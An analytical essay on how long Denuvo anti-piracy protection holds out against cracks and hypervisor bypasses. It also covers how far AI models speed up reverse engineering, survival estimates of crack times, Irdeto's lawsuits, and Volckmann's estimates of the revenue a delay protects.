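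De Sutter and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely consider how attackers would adapt. Attackers look for the easiest route to their goal, yet only seven papers both introduced a new technique and evaluated countermeasures against it. With Denuvo, for example, an experiment in late 2025 could have measured precisely how long experts needed to understand the virtualized code, but the result would have done little to predict the hypervisor bypasses, whose makers did not need to understand that code. The release history of protected games is noisy, but it is better evidence of how long Denuvo lasts.

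Their survey describes the aim of software protection as making an attacker's return on investment negative. That aim applies better to a commercial counterfeiter than to Voksi, who was pursuing a grudge. Against someone like him, the extra hours matter mainly because the game is selling in the meantime.

### How much AI speeds up the work

AI systems could reduce the time a crack takes by making experts faster or by enabling more people to do the work. Researchers have documented both effects on ordinary programs, but the evidence on obfuscated programs is more limited and more mixed.

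Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, had 48 people reverse engineer two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. With the model, the 24 novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98 percent and matched the experts'. The 24 experts gained almost nothing, and the model's false statements sometimes misled them. The model let people assess functions containing well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but this speedup probably helps little with instructions that an obfuscator has just invented. Practitioners surveyed for the paper said that language models were less effective on large or obfuscated code.

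Those participants worked in 2024 and 2025 with the models of the time. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine AI models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best humans. The models took around 11 minutes on each, while the humans had taken 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other, making the models 7.2 and 4.2 times faster.

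Dividing Denuvo's crack times by seven would be a mistake, because both programs in the study were compact and, although they used encryption, the study does not describe any obfuscation of their code. The models also benefited from decompilers, which turn machine code into something more readable. When Doria and colleagues supplied the complete decompiled code at once, the average score across all nine models rose. Complete disassembly, a more literal listing of the machine's instructions, brought no reliable improvement. Obfuscation that confuses decompilers removes some of this help. Real programs can also be too long for a model to take in. In the worst-affected group, 39 percent were too long, even when decompiled, for a model with a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

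More computing time doesn't necessarily get a model past the difficult part of reverse engineering. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and recorded how far each attempt got. On the hard puzzles, models typically mapped the program's structure but failed to work out what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded when the model was given a larger budget or more reasoning effort. If that holds for commercial protection, a better model would help a cracker more than running the same one for longer.

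*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) reports a test of obfuscated code with over two million program variants. Reasoning models held up best as the obfuscation got heavier. Under severe obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 63 percent on a measure of how much of the original meaning survived, compared with 58 percent for a model trained for deobfuscation. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. But a crack must run without crashing, so a partly correct reconstruction would still need a lot of repair.

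Security companies that have tested newer models disagree on how much protection still helps. TrustedSec, a consultancy, says that AI cut the work of reverse engineering five commercial security products from weeks to days, with a person still checking the results. By contrast, Bear (2026) reports in *The Mythos Era* that Claude Opus 4.7 gave up looking for vulnerabilities in a protected program after using 970 times as many tokens as a successful analysis of the unprotected version. Bear works for Thales, which sells such protection, and finding a vulnerability is a different task from removing a licence check. Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on programs obfuscated with Tigress and found that models can defeat various levels of obfuscation, but that heavy obfuscation greatly increases the time and cost. It also found that defences aimed specifically at AI models are cheap and quick to develop,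 so sellers can exploit AI's weaknesses too. After a customer declared obfuscation finished, Quarkslab tested AI agents on progressively hardened programs and concluded that the customer was wrong, though not entirely.

Specialized tools may matter more than general models, because a cracker can reuse them on the next game. The small language model in *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* identified the main parts of a virtualized program, such as its handlers, with 99.8 percent accuracy. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) presents a fully automated tool that outperformed existing public tools on programs protected with VMProtect. Identifying the handlers is only the start of a crack, but without such tools a cracker has to repeat that work for every new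 build.

None of these tests used Denuvo, so any estimate for it is a guess. In the invented example, if AI made half of the work on the first game four times faster, the total would fall from 720 hours to 450, or from 24 weeks to 15. Even if that half took no time, the other half would take 12 weeks. Extra people could help more. If AI brought three novices up to the level of the one expert, the four would need 6 weeks. Basque and colleagues saw novices catch up this way, but on programs far easier than a Denuvo game.

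## Measured crack times from 2014 to 2026

Denuvo has lasted less than a day in some games and years in others. The average of the known crack times is a poor predictor of how long it will last in the next game, because it leaves out the many games that nobody has cracked yet or whose publishers removed Denuvo before anyone did.

### Counting games without a crack

Four years before Denuvo came out, Grimshaw (2010) measured protection in *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?* by the number of days until someone can find, download and play a pirated copy. This works well for games that pirates have already cracked, but the number of days is not yet known for the others.

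Suppose a publisher tracks five protected games for 20 weeks. Crackers break three of them, in weeks 1, 4 and 10. The publisher removes Denuvo from the fourth in week 6, and the fifth is still uncracked in week 20. The three crack times average 5 weeks. That average is too low because it leaves out the other two games, which both went more than 5 weeks without being cracked.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and they usually deal with it by means of the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Whenever a crack appears, one counts the games that were still protected and uncracked just before it and works out what share of them survived. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability that a game lasts beyond time $t$:

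$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which a crack appears, $d_i$ is the number of games cracked at that time, and $n_i$ is the number at risk just before.

| Week | Event | Games at risk | Share surviving | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crack | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Crack | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | Publisher removes Denuvo | 3 | No crack | 0.6 |
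| 10 | Crack | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | Record ends | 1 | No crack | 0.3 |

The game that loses Denuvo in week 6 counts as uncracked until then and is excluded after that. Two games are left when the last crack arrives in week 10, so that crack halves the survival estimate from 0.6 to 0.3. This is the first time the estimate falls below one half, so the estimated median is 10 weeks, twice the average crack time of the cracked games. Five games are too few for much confidence, and the usual standard error for the final 0.3 is about 0.24.

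The method also assumes that the game that dropped Denuvo would otherwise have faced the same risk of being cracked as the games that kept it. If it had kept Denuvo, the final figure should be 0.2 if crackers would have broken it in week 7, or 0.4 if it would have lasted past week 20. The estimate is too optimistic if the publisher removed Denuvo because a crack looked imminent, and too pessimistic if the publisher removed it because the game no longer sold and crackers had lost interest too.

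Kotaku Australia listed seven early games whose publishers had dropped Denuvo voluntarily, two of them (Homefront: The Revolution and The Climb) before anyone had cracked them. The other five were cracked first, so removal does not affect their measured crack times. Removal has since become common. DSOGaming lists 30 games that have lost Denuvo, and according to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*, Square Enix and some other publishers often disable it after six months. Crack times much longer than six months therefore come mostly from games whose publishers kept the protection unusually long. Just Cause 3 lost it only in December 2025, ten years after release.

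The risk to a Denuvo game depends on the date as well as on the game's age. The hypervisor bypass reached games of every age within a few months. In April 2026, PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* cited a count by Reddit's CrackWatch forum in which every protected game outside virtual reality had a crack or bypass. Mortal Kombat 1 was then two and a half years old and Crimson Desert about a month old. Their average age, about 16 months, would have been useless to a publisher releasing a game in May. It makes more sense to draw separate survival curves for cracks and bypasses in each release period, though even Volckmann's sample of 86 games would leave few games for some of the curves.

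### Irdeto's own figures

Denuvo's *Anti-Piracy* (2023), a one-page advertisement, gives an average of 180 crack-free days. Irdeto's current product page repeats that number and, further down, gives an average protection of more than 365 days. Irdeto does not explain how it calculated either number.

Irdeto could have reported both numbers honestly if it treated uncracked games differently in each. In the five-game example, the cracked games average 5 weeks. Counting every game up to the last week it was known to be protected and uncracked gives an average of 8.2 weeks, which rises every week that the last game stays that way. Oddly, the 180-day figure has not changed since 2023, although pirates have bypassed nearly the whole catalogue since then. The figure may be out of date or may leave out bypasses.

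The share of games still uncracked 14 days after release would be more useful to publishers than an average crack time, even a correct one. In its 2022 datasheet, Irdeto calls those 14 days critical, and an average doesn't show how many games lasted through them. If five games are cracked on the day of release and five last 360 days, the average is 180 days, but only half of the launches are protected. The average is the same when all ten games last 180 days and every launch is protected.

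The datasheet does give crack dates for one pair of games, which Irdeto does not name. A publisher released the first with Denuvo in May 2016, and it was cracked in May 2017. The publisher released a prequel without Denuvo in September 2017, and pirates had it on the day of release. Irdeto compares the two games' sales over 15 weeks, while the protected game was still uncracked. It does not present 15 weeks as a target or promise that other games will last that long. Irdeto chose the example, and the protected game came out during one of Denuvo's best periods. By the time the prequel came out, games with Denuvo were often cracked in less than a day.

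### Dates for individual games

In one of the best-known cases, a working bypass for Pragmata was available before the game came out. DSOGaming reported it the day before release and PCGamesN dated it to two days before, so it was certainly available one day early and probably two. Until then, according to DSOGaming, hypervisor bypasses had typically appeared a day or two after release.

For three other games, the available reports give only the latest possible date of the first bypass. Resident Evil Requiem had one before its full crack, since Tom's Hardware compared how the two versions ran. Crimson Desert and Assassin's Creed Shadows had theirs by April 2026 if the CrackWatch count was right. Updated bypasses for both came out later, according to PlayGround.ru's *Вышли новые версии гипервизор-обхода Denuvo для Assassin's Creed Shadows и Crimson Desert*. Shadows had been on sale for 13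 months by that April, so it may have gone a long time without a pirated copy, while Crimson Desert went a month at most.

Phantom Blade Zero came out on 29 October 2026, and PlayGround.ru reported that a group called ARTIFACT bypassed its protection the same day. Lenta.ru's *Хакер взломал защиту Denuvo в Phantom Blade Zero* (2026) reported that voices38 had fully cracked the game by 23 November, 25 days after release.

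Older reports distinguish less carefully between cracks and bypasses. Codex Gamicus, a gaming wiki, describes a "crack" by the Chinese group 3DM almost a month after Electronic Arts released Dragon Age: Inquisition in November 2014. According to Goebl's account of the pirated copies then in circulation, it was a bypass. Denuvo said Doom held for nearly four months, but that seems to count only the time until the crack, because Voksi's activation bypass already worked in August 2016, about three months after release. For Black Myth: Wukong, a headline linked in PC Guru's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026) puts the crack a year and a half after release.

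In the table, a dash means that the sources give no date.

| Game | PC release | First bypass | First crack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Age: Inquisition | November 2014 | Almost a month after release | – | Codex Gamicus |
| Rise of the Tomb Raider | January 2016 | – | August 2016 (over six months) | Business Insider |
| Doom | May 2016 | August 2016 (about three months) | Nearly four months after release | Vice, DSOGaming |
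| Unnamed game | May 2016 | – | May 2017 (about a year) | Irdeto |
| Various games | 2017 | – | Regularly within a day (may include bypasses) | Schneier |
| Mortal Kombat 1 | September 2023 | By April 2026 | 5–6 September 2026 (about three years) | PCGamesN, Notebookcheck |
| Black Myth: Wukong | August 2024 | – | About a year and a half after release | PC Guru |
| Assassin's Creed Shadows | March 2025 | By April 2026 | – | PCGamesN, PlayGround.ru |
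| Resident Evil Requiem | February 2026 | Before the crack | A little over 40 days after release | Tom's Hardware |
| Crimson Desert | March 2026 | By April 2026 | – | PCGamesN, PlayGround.ru |
| Pragmata | April 2026 | One or two days before release | About a month after release | DSOGaming, PCGamesN, Notebookcheck |
| LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight | May 2026 | – | Around release day | Notebookcheck |
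| Phantom Blade Zero | 29 October 2026 | Release day | By 23 November 2026 (25 days) | PlayGround.ru, Lenta.ru |
| Dragon Quest Monsters: The Withered World | Around the start of December 2026 | Release day | – | PlayGround.ru |

The games in the table are mostly famous ones, and reporters write about a crack when it is unusually fast or unusually slow. The table is therefore better for following changes over time than for estimating a typical delay.

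### Why the delay grew and shrank

Denuvo succeeded early on because it was new, and crackers had no earlier work on it to reuse. In 2014, pirates normally had a big PC game on the day it came out, but Dragon Age: Inquisition lasted a month. A Denuvo spokesperson told Parkin (2016), in *Can 'hard to crack' Denuvo win the cat-and-mouse game of PC piracy?*, that the company constantly applied security updates to stay one step ahead. In the earlier formula, $R$, the research still needed to crack a version, started high and rose again with each update.

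Crack times fell once crackers understood enough of Denuvo's design to reuse their work. The August 2016 crack of Rise of the Tomb Raider took over six months, but by October 2017 Schneier described Denuvo as regularly cracked within a day. Extra people alone can't easily explain such a large drop in little more than a year. A reusable method explains it much better, such as the one TechPowerUp described at about that time, in which groups generated their own licence files.

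Competition probably also shortened crack times. iGuRu.gr's *The Scene, δέκα χρόνια μετά* (2026) describes the piracy scene of that era as a leaderless community whose groups raced to release a game first. The publisher's delay lasts only until the fastest group finishes. If three groups would need 3, 8 and 15 weeks, the delay is 3 weeks, and discouraging the two slower groups would not extend it.

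A new version then restored some of the delay. When the Italian group CPY defeated version 4.8 around the start of 2018, Denuvo had already prepared an unannounced successor, according to TechPowerUp. Voksi called it version 5.0 because so much had changed. Several upcoming games were to use it, and a silent update had already added it to Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite, which was on sale at the time. Keeping a finished version in reserve shortens the time crackers have to use a working method.

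The recovery was uneven. In August 2018, Lucas Catranis of Irdeto told GamesIndustry.biz that people on sites such as CrackWatch were increasingly impatient for cracks. That suggests longer waits, though Catranis had an interest in saying so. But that November, TorrentFreak (2018) wrote that many protected games had been cracked within days or weeks over the previous couple of years. Irdeto was by then arguing that even a day or an hour of protection was worth having, which it would have had less reason to argue if it could count on months.

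A shortage of crackers probably explains much of the longer delays in the early 2020s. Apparently only two people were working on cracking Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, and many games stayed uncracked as a result. Mortal Kombat 1 went three years without a full crack, and Star Wars Outlaws, released in August 2024, went two. Denuvo's complaint against voices38, which Van der Sar reproduces in part, lists several older annual sports games, including FIFA 20, FIFA 21 and PES 2020. If voices38 was the first to crack FIFA 20, its protection outlasted the game's commercial life, since Electronic Arts replaces each edition after a year. The complaint doesn't give the dates of the cracks or rule out earlier ones by other people.

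A publisher that licensed Denuvo in 2023 may have got years of protection, but partly because hardly anyone was trying to remove it. Neither the publisher nor Irdeto controlled how many people tried, and the lull ended quickly.

In 2026, the hypervisor bypass gave pirates a method that needed little extra work per game, so the time to a first bypass fell sharply for almost the whole catalogue at once. Full cracks also became faster. voices38 had usually released one every week and a half to two weeks, according to PlayGround.ru, and then published five together in early September. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, notes that they followed a 21-day pause and concludes that the cracker's tools have become highly effective. If voices38 did all the work on the five during the pause, that is one game every 4.2 days, or 2.5 to 3.3 times the earlier pace.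 Some of the work may have been done earlier, which would make the real improvement smaller. Notebookcheck also sees signs of a refined toolkit that works more generally on new releases.

So far, the new pace of cracking has mostly cleared a backlog of older games. Only four of the 26 games in the complaint came out in 2026: Resident Evil Requiem, Pragmata, LEGO Batman and 007 First Light. Crack times for new releases have not fallen steadily. Requiem took just over 40 days, Pragmata about a month, LEGO Batman almost no time and Phantom Blade Zero 25 days. Requiem, Pragmata and Phantom Blade Zero had no full crack after two weeks, so Denuvo still partly protects games from people who refuse to use a bypass. It gave Pragmata and Phantom Blade Zero no protection on the first day from people willing to use one.

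### New versions against the hypervisor bypass

At the end of March 2026, Irdeto's Daniel Butschek promised "updated security versions" for games affected by the hypervisor bypasses, with no loss of performance, according to PCGamesN. Such updates would mainly help new releases. Pragmata was bypassed two or three weeks later, which was too soon after the promise to judge whether the updates work.

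By the autumn, Irdeto had built protection against hypervisors into the latest Denuvo, and it seems to have had some effect. In October, according to PlayGround.ru, ARTIFACT was looking for people with different processors and operating systems to test an updated hypervisor on Star Wars: Galactic Racer and Planet Zoo 2, which suggests that the old one no longer worked on those games. When ARTIFACT then bypassed Phantom Blade Zero, PlayGround.ru reported in its headline that release-day bypasses were back, which implies that they had stopped for a while.

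The interruption was short. PlayGround.ru reported that ARTIFACT soon afterwards released fixes that stopped crashes and added mod support in its bypasses of games with the newest Denuvo. Around the start of December, a bypass for Dragon Quest Monsters was again released on the same day as the game.

The new version therefore appears to have delayed cracks of some games by a few weeks at most. It may also have made the first bypasses less reliable, since ARTIFACT had to repair them. Even a few weeks can be valuable for a game in its launch window. But ARTIFACT could apply the improved hypervisor to the next game as well, so the benefit went mainly to games released before the hypervisor was ready. To delay cracks of every release by several weeks, Irdeto would have to make another effective change each time the pirates catch up.

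### Police and lawsuits

Irdeto can also try to reduce the number of people cracking Denuvo. In 2018, Denuvo filed a complaint against Voksi with the Bulgarian authorities, and police took his server and PC, according to his account in USgamer's *Anti-Tamper Software Maker Denuvo Files Lawsuit Against DRM Hacker Voksi*. He asked Denuvo for a peaceful resolution, and the company replied that the matter was up to prosecutors. Voksi then announced that he could no longer make cracks.

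The raid removed Voksi, one of the most productive people cracking Denuvo, but it is hard to say how much delay this added, because the new version of the protection and Irdeto's takeover came in the same year and other groups were still active. The TorrentFreak article on quick cracks and Irdeto's defence of one-day protection came out only after the raid. The later shortage of crackers suggests that losing individuals can matter a great deal when so few people have the skills, though no source establishes that others stopped because of what happened to Voksi.

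Denuvo is trying something similar with the suit it filed on 14 September 2026 over 26 games against voices38, whom it cannot name. As far as Van der Sar knows, this is its first suit against a cracker in a US court. Denuvo wants damages and an injunction that would also cover games that do not exist yet.

The suit's clearest effect so far has been on DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the hypervisor bypasses. On 27 September, news spread that the group had disbanded because of the suit, and a member confirmed the decision in a message that circulated on Reddit. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, counts more than 60 games that the group had bypassed. DenuvOwO was not a defendant, so the prospect of legal trouble was apparently enough to make it disband.

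That did not stop the bypasses. Sobiraj mentions a forum user who suspected that the group's releases contained the source code and that others could easily take over. PlayGround.ru reported that ARTIFACT was soon updating DenuvOwO's bypasses for Borderlands 4, Crimson Desert and two other games, and that it had already released its own for EA Sports FC 27 and Ace Combat 8. The site also reported that ARTIFACT returned in October, after a gap of several weeks, with a bypass of a new Final Fantasy game. Legal pressure thus seems to work better against a skill that one person has learned over years than against a method that its developers have documented and shared.

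It has not yet worked against voices38 either. Denuvo first asked Valve, Reddit and Discord for information without a court order. Valve and Reddit declined on privacy grounds and Discord did not respond, according to Van der Sar. The court authorized subpoenas on 16 October, and the platforms had until 3 November to comply. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, reports what Denuvo got:

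- Discord sent a one-page record of a deleted account with no email address, telephone number or IP address.
- Reddit sent nothing and raised eleven objections, including one based on the First Amendment.
- Valve sent records for seven Steam accounts. They had seven different email addresses and several billing names, and their payment and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.

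One of the Steam accounts changed its name to "[deleted]" on the day the court authorized the subpoenas. Denuvo believes this shows that voices38 knows about the case. In late November it asked the court for another 90 days to identify voices38 and serve the lawsuit. It wants to follow up with the email and internet providers identified through Valve's data, and is considering investigating a private tracker and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each release. Most of these steps would require further permission from the court or legal proceedings abroad.

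voices38 wrote on Reddit after the suit that everything would continue as normal, and released a crack of Atomfall in October and one of Phantom Blade Zero in November. The lawsuit could still be useful to Denuvo without a name. If nobody appears to defend the case, the court may issue a default judgment, and Van der Sar notes that an injunction would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed. That would make a crack harder to find, but it would have to happen within days of a release to protect much of the launch window.

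## How much revenue a delay protects

A crack can only reduce a game's future sales, and three months after release, most interested players have already paid. The price is also highest at launch, as Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* points out, so an early week of protection covers much more revenue than a later one.

Take a game that would earn $10 million if nobody could pirate it: $4 million in the first week, $2 million in the second, $1 million in the third and $3 million over the rest of its life. If one buyer in five takes a free copy whenever one is available, a crack on release day costs the publisher $2 million. A crack one week later costs $1.2 million, and after three weeks the figure is down to $600,000. As a formula, the share of total revenue lost to a crack at time $T$ is

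$$L(T) = d \times F(T)$$

where $F(T)$ is the share of revenue still to come at that time and $d$ is displacement, the fraction of those later sales that piracy takes away.

Estimates of $F$ vary a lot. In Dodd's figures from 2001, 50 to 70 percent of a game's sales come after the first two months. Irdeto's *Game Piracy Results in Over $21 Million in Lost Revenue* (2018) puts up to 80 percent of the sales of highly anticipated games in the first 14 days, and half of those in the first four. If one buyer in five again turns to piracy, two weeks of protection would save a game that reaches 80 percent 16 percent of its revenue, and later protection would save only another 4 percent. A game with Dodd's pattern would still have 10 to 14 percent of its revenue at stake after two months. Publishers know their own sales patterns, but displacement is much harder to measure.

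### Using the timing of cracks

Players pirate games for much the same reasons that they buy them, so comparing the sales of heavily pirated and rarely pirated games doesn't show how piracy affects sales. Anders Drachen of Aalborg University tracked 12.6 million BitTorrent users over three months in 2010 and 2011. According to PC Gamer's *BitTorrent study finds game piracy not as rampant as some have claimed*, a game's review score correlated strongly with how often people pirated it. Good games also sell better, so a naive comparison would suggest that piracy increases sales.

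*Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a peer-reviewed article by the economist William Volckmann published online in 2024, covers 86 games released on Steam with Denuvo between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke the protection at very different times, and Volckmann used what he calls, in a sentence quoted by TweakTown, "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the date of a crack is unrelated to how well a game is selling, the games not yet cracked show how the others would have sold without a crack.

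In a hypothetical example, two games each sell 10,000 copies in their third week, and one is cracked at the end of that week. In the fourth week, the intact game sells 7,000 copies and the cracked one sells 5,670. Sales of both fall, as sales of nearly all games do, but the cracked game sells 19 percent less than the intact one, and that difference is the estimate of displacement. The study measures how much more sales drop when there is a crack. Some readers commenting on Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* pointed this out to several others who had objected that game sales always drop after launch.

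Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann had to infer them. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he used the number of new Steam user reviews and, for single-player games only, the average number of active players. He estimated that a crack reduced a game's revenue by around 19 percent in each week the crack was available.

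The effect on total revenue depends on when the crack arrives. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports a loss of about 20 percent if the crack comes in the release week, 5 percent if it comes after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve. These figures fit the formula above reasonably well. If displacement is a constant 19 percent, a 5 percent loss at six weeks means about 26 percent of revenue was still to come (0.19 × 0.26 ≈ 0.05), so these games would have made around three quarters of their money in the first six weeks.

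Volckmann also estimated how much revenue Denuvo had actually protected in his sample. Mui, in *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*, quotes the abstract, which gives a mean of 15 percent of total revenue and a median of 20 percent. These are easy to confuse with the losses. The protected amount is the loss a game would have suffered from a crack at launch minus the loss it did suffer. Five invented games show how the mean and median can differ:

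| Time of crack | Revenue lost | Revenue protected |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | 20% | 0% |
| Week 6 | 5% | 15% |
| After week 12 | About 0% | 20% |
| After week 12 | About 0% | 20% |
| Never | 0% | 20% |

The mean of the last column is 15 percent and the median is 20. In Volckmann's real sample, according to Mein-MMO, three quarters of the games went uncracked for about seven weeks and half for five months. More than half therefore outlasted the period in which a crack affects revenue and got the full 20 percent, while the early cracks lowered the mean.

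Some press reports misstate these findings. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* presents the 15 and 20 percent figures as the revenue that cracked games lost in their first twelve weeks, but they are the revenue that Denuvo saved. Slashdot says that piracy costs publishers 19 percent of revenue on average when a game is cracked, but that figure applies to revenue in the weeks after the crack, not to the game's total revenue. Mein-MMO calls the difference minimal after 28 days, which is hard to reconcile with a 5 percent loss at six weeks.

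### A loss curve

A simple curve through the reported figures for launch and week 6 helps to estimate the loss at other times:

$$L(T) = 0.20 \times e^{-0.231T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of weeks from release to the crack. The loss falls to a quarter of its initial value in six weeks, so the weekly decay rate is ln(4) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.231 and the loss halves every three weeks. This curve is only an illustration fitted to two reported figures, and Volckmann's own model may have a different shape. The curve gives a loss of 1.25 percent at week 12, which is compatible with his "nearly zero".

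For a game that would earn $10 million without piracy, the curve gives:

| Week of the crack | Share of revenue lost | Revenue lost | Saved compared with a crack at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | $1,590,000 | $410,000 |
| 2 | 12.6% | $1,260,000 | $740,000 |
| 3 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 6 | 5% | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 9 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $1,750,000 |
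| 12 | 1.25% | $125,000 | $1,875,000 |

The first three weeks of protection are worth as much as all the later ones combined. By week 12, only $125,000 is left to protect, which fits Volckmann's advice against keeping Denuvo beyond three months.

Combining the curve with Mein-MMO's figures on how long the games went uncracked gives a rough check on the reported 15 percent. If the cracks in the first seven weeks were spread evenly, the average protected revenue would be about 17 percent. The two figures would match if many of those cracks came in the first few days, which is plausible given how quickly crackers were breaking Denuvo in 2017.

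Irdeto argued in 2018 that even a day or an hour of protection is worth having. The curve implies that one day would save about 0.65 percent of revenue, or $65,000 for this game, and one hour about $2,750. But a curve fitted to weekly figures is unreliable over such short periods. If a game makes 40 percent of its sales in four days, as Irdeto's figures imply for the most anticipated ones, each of those days brings in 10 percent of its revenue, and a day's protection would save around $200,000. A day could therefore be worth buying for a few very large releases, but an hour would still be worth little.

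An unpredictable delay protects less revenue on average than a reliable one of the same average length, because the curve is steepest at the start. If crackers break one game on release day and another after twelve weeks, the average loss is 10.6 percent. If they break both after six weeks, it is 5 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* notes that publishers have no solid way to predict how long Denuvo will last in their game.

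### How far to trust the 20 percent

Volckmann's design is good, and his study is much better evidence than anything the industry has published. But the 20 percent figure is the least certain of his results, because few of his games were cracked very early. If three quarters of the 86 went uncracked for about seven weeks, only around 21 were cracked sooner, and fewer still in their first week. The estimate for a crack on release day therefore relies heavily on how buyers behaved later.

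A Slashdot reader pointed out that this estimate assumes people who buy a game immediately are as willing to pirate it as those who buy it weeks later. They may be less willing, since someone who pays full price on the first day is often a fan who would have paid anyway. If displacement were only 10 percent during the first six weeks and 19 percent after that, a release-day crack would cost about 12 percent of total revenue instead of 20 (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.19 × 0.26 ≈ 0.12). The estimate could also be too low, since impatient players who would pirate a new game may buy it at launch because there is no crack and they don't want to wait. These players could also be the hardest to observe later.

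The sales data are another weakness. Reviews and player counts are reasonable indicators of how sales change from week to week, but neither records the price people paid. Player counts also miss purchases that nobody plays. Yarmosh found in *Essays in Industrial Organization* that, as of March 2019, players had never opened around 29 percent of the games in their libraries. This wouldn't bias the result if the unopened share were the same for cracked and uncracked games and stayed constant over time. However, people probably leave more games unopened when they buy them at a discount, so player counts may understate late sales.

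The claim that nothing is left to protect after twelve weeks depends on how much revenue comes later. If a game still had 30 percent of its revenue to come and displacement stayed at 19 percent, a crack would cost it 5.7 percent of its total revenue. Volckmann's near-zero figure for the loss therefore requires that late revenue be very small, or that late buyers care much less about whether a free copy exists. KitGuru reports that new sales become negligible, but Mein-MMO considers sales after six months still relevant. A publisher whose games sell steadily for years should probably check its own sales records before applying the twelve-week rule.

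Volckmann tested whether crack dates were random and found no characteristic of a game that explained how soon crackers broke it. He examined price and user ratings, among other characteristics, according to heise online, and TechSpot adds popularity, genre and gameplay mechanics. This supports his method, because if crackers had tended to target the best-selling games first, the comparison would mix the effect of the crack with the effect of being a bestseller.

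That doesn't settle the matter, though, because a moderate preference among crackers for certain games could easily go undetected in a sample of only 86. TechSpot also adds the condition that piracy groups had to be interested in the game, and games that don't interest them may well sell poorly. Cracks were also fast around 2017 and slow in the early 2020s, so comparing fast cracks with slow ones partly means comparing different years. Unless the model allows for this, changes in how games sold over those years could look like an effect of piracy.

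A few Slashdot readers objected that they had bought games after pirating them, in one case many years later. Volckmann's weekly comparison should count purchases made within weeks, but it would miss those made years later or spent on the publisher's next game, so the true loss would be smaller than estimated. Nobody in the discussion offered data on how common such purchases are.

A forum user called Saizaku asked how Volckmann chose his "uncracked counterfactual" and how anyone could be sure that the crack caused the difference in revenue. The comparison over time answers much of this because it uses a game's own sales before the crack as the baseline. A permanent difference in quality between two games therefore shouldn't affect the result much, though a difference in how fast their sales decline still would.

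### Buyers who refuse Denuvo

All 86 games launched with Denuvo, so the study cannot show what they would have earned without it. This limits its use to a publisher deciding whether to use Denuvo at all. If a player refuses to buy any game with Denuvo, cracked and uncracked games both lose the sale, so comparing them does not measure the loss. Readers in both discussions raised this point, and some said they avoid such games themselves.

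Suppose 100 people would buy a game if it had no Denuvo and nobody could pirate it, but five of them refuse to buy it with Denuvo. With unbroken protection, the publisher sells 95 copies. Without Denuvo, piracy from the first day takes 20 percent of sales and leaves 80. Denuvo therefore gains the publisher 15 sales, but comparing a cracked Denuvo game (76 sales) with an uncracked one (95) suggests a gain of 19. If 20 people refused, Denuvo would gain nothing, yet Volckmann's method would still give a 20 percent loss from piracy.

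There seems to be no good estimate of how many buyers refuse games with Denuvo. Complaints on gaming forums come from unusually engaged players and probably exaggerate the number. Still, some publishers see value in pleasing this group. In October 2024 Electronic Arts announced that Dragon Age: The Veilguard would come without Denuvo, telling players "we trust you". GamesRadar+'s *Anti-piracy company Denuvo is tired of gamers saying its DRM is bad* describes such decisions as a quick public relations win. One release can't show whether leaving Denuvo out helped sales, because nobody knows how the same game would have sold with it.

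### Counting downloads as lost sales

Games companies have said a great deal about piracy but published few estimates of what it costs them. CinemaBlend's *Publishers Think 90% Of PC Gamers Are Pirates* quotes Svensson, a publishing executive, who said his company had tried to work out its real losses and found them "incredibly hard" to quantify because the calculation depends on assumptions that nobody can check. In September 2017 ISFE, the European games industry's trade body, wrote that the industry does not publish loss estimates because piracy affects companies so differently. In the same document, *Ecorys Analysis on the Impact of Copyright Infringement* (2018), ISFE nevertheless claims that piracy costs the industry "countless lost sales every year".

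Companies that sell protection have been more willing to estimate losses. In November 2018 Irdeto put the "total potential loss" from two weeks of piracy of one major sports game at $21,336,283. The game had no anti-tamper protection, and a crack appeared on the day of release. Irdeto detected 355,664 downloads through BitTorrent.

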